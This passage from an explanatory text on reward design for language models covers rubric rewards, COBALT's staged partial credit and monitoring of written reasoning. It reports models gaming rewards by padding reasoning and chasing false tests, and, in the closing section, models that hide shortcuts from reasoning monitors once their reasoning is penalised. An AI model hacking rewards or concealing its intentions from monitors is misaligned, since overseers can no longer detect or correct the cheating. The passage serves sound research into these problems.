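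These are some of the most direct measurements of whether readable features can help reduce hacking, and they are encouraging. However, unlike a component family, the method starts with an opaque reward and removes features that people already suspect, so it first needs examples of the hacking, which would not include a new exploit. The feature names are also a language model's summaries of passages, and a name could be as misleading as the "efficiency bonus" in the pot-lifting reward. The method flags features by their contribution, so it can find the right one even if the name is wrong, but a person relying on the name might wrongly keep or remove it.

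### Scoring listed criteria

Developers can also choose readable criteria before training. A rubric reward for a medical answer might give separate points for naming the likely causes, mentioning warning signs and using plain language, and add them up. This has the same structure as a component family, except that a language model usually scores the response on each criterion.

The list restricts which criteria the judge should consider, but not how it scores them. Yang and colleagues report that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and can be influenced by the order of the options. If the same judge scores every criterion, a long, confident response might gain points on all of them. Splitting the score into ten parts would then make one error look like ten separate pieces of evidence.

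Rubrics can still reveal faults that the final answer doesn't. Fu and colleagues cite work that uses them to assess the steps of an argument, because rewarding only the final answer can reinforce invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right conclusion.

Researchers could test whether listing criteria reduces hacking by training two copies of a model with the same judge, rewarding one with the sum of the rubric scores and the other with a single overall score. People or a separate judge would then assess both models' responses, and the better reward would be the one whose increases correspond more closely to real improvement. Both copies would need the same limits on the total reward, since a reward's range can have a large effect.

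### Partial credit for programs

The share of tests that a program passes is easy to understand and requires no learned judge. It can still be a poor reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained language models to write and revise programs. In preliminary studies, they found that using the pass rate directly as a reward encouraged models to keep producing partly correct programs. They give no figures for this, but they changed the reward because of it:

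| Tests passed | Pass rate as reward | Correctness reward in COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.5 to just under 1 | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | Above 0 and below 0.5 | 0 |
| None | 0 | −0.1 |

Suppose a model can write either a safe program that always passes 90% of the tests but never handles the hardest cases, or a more ambitious one that passes every test with probability p and otherwise passes none. If the reward is the pass rate, the safe program scores 0.9, so the ambitious one has the higher expected reward only if p is above 90%. Under the staged reward, the safe program scores 0.2 and the ambitious one averages p − 0.1(1 − p), which is higher whenever p is above about 27%.

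Both rewards use the same readable measurement, so the designer could not have chosen between them from a list containing only "tests passed". To solve the problem, the designer had to change the shape of the component. Changing the weight on the pass rate would not have worked, because doubling it would also double the reward for the safe program.

The full COBALT reward has two more terms. One gives 0.1 times the improvement in pass rate over the best earlier program rather than the latest one, so a model gains nothing from this term by breaking a program and fixing it again.

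The other checks the format. It subtracts 0.9 for an invalid response and otherwise adds a small bonus for longer reasoning and for certain keywords in it. Anyone reading this rule can see that it rewards padding. Yang and colleagues warn that dense rewards can teach models to insert transition words and logical markers that make weak reasoning look rigorous. Chen and colleagues limit the danger by capping the total reward at 1. A correct program in a valid format already reaches the cap, so extra keywords add nothing, but they can still raise the reward for a program that fails.

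A better reward did not stop the models from following bad feedback after training. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 problems and showed the models the results. They counted how often a model changed its program to satisfy one of these false tests. Qwen3 8B did so 229 times before training and 855 times after. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a program counted only if it also passed all the correct public tests, and a more skilled model passes them more often.

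When the researchers added false tests to the training data, the count fell to 85. On the same problems, 50.5% of programs were correct after the final revision, compared with 41.4% without the added data. But the model did slightly worse on a separate programming benchmark, apparently because it had become less likely to accept feedback. In 64 of the 85 remaining cases, it had ended up working on a different problem from the one in the instructions.

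### Penalising the words instead of the shortcut

Language models that reason in writing often mention a shortcut before they take it, so people can monitor the text for signs of cheating. Developers may also be tempted to include the text in the reward. A term that penalises talk of cheating would be easy to interpret, but a model can improve its score on that term by not mentioning cheating, even if it still cheats.

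Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

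If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone counting only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the process that had put pressure on it. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate throughout training. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

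Yang and colleagues describe a similar result from Baker and colleagues, who found that light pressure on written reasoning could improve performance, but strong penalties taught models to hide their intentions.
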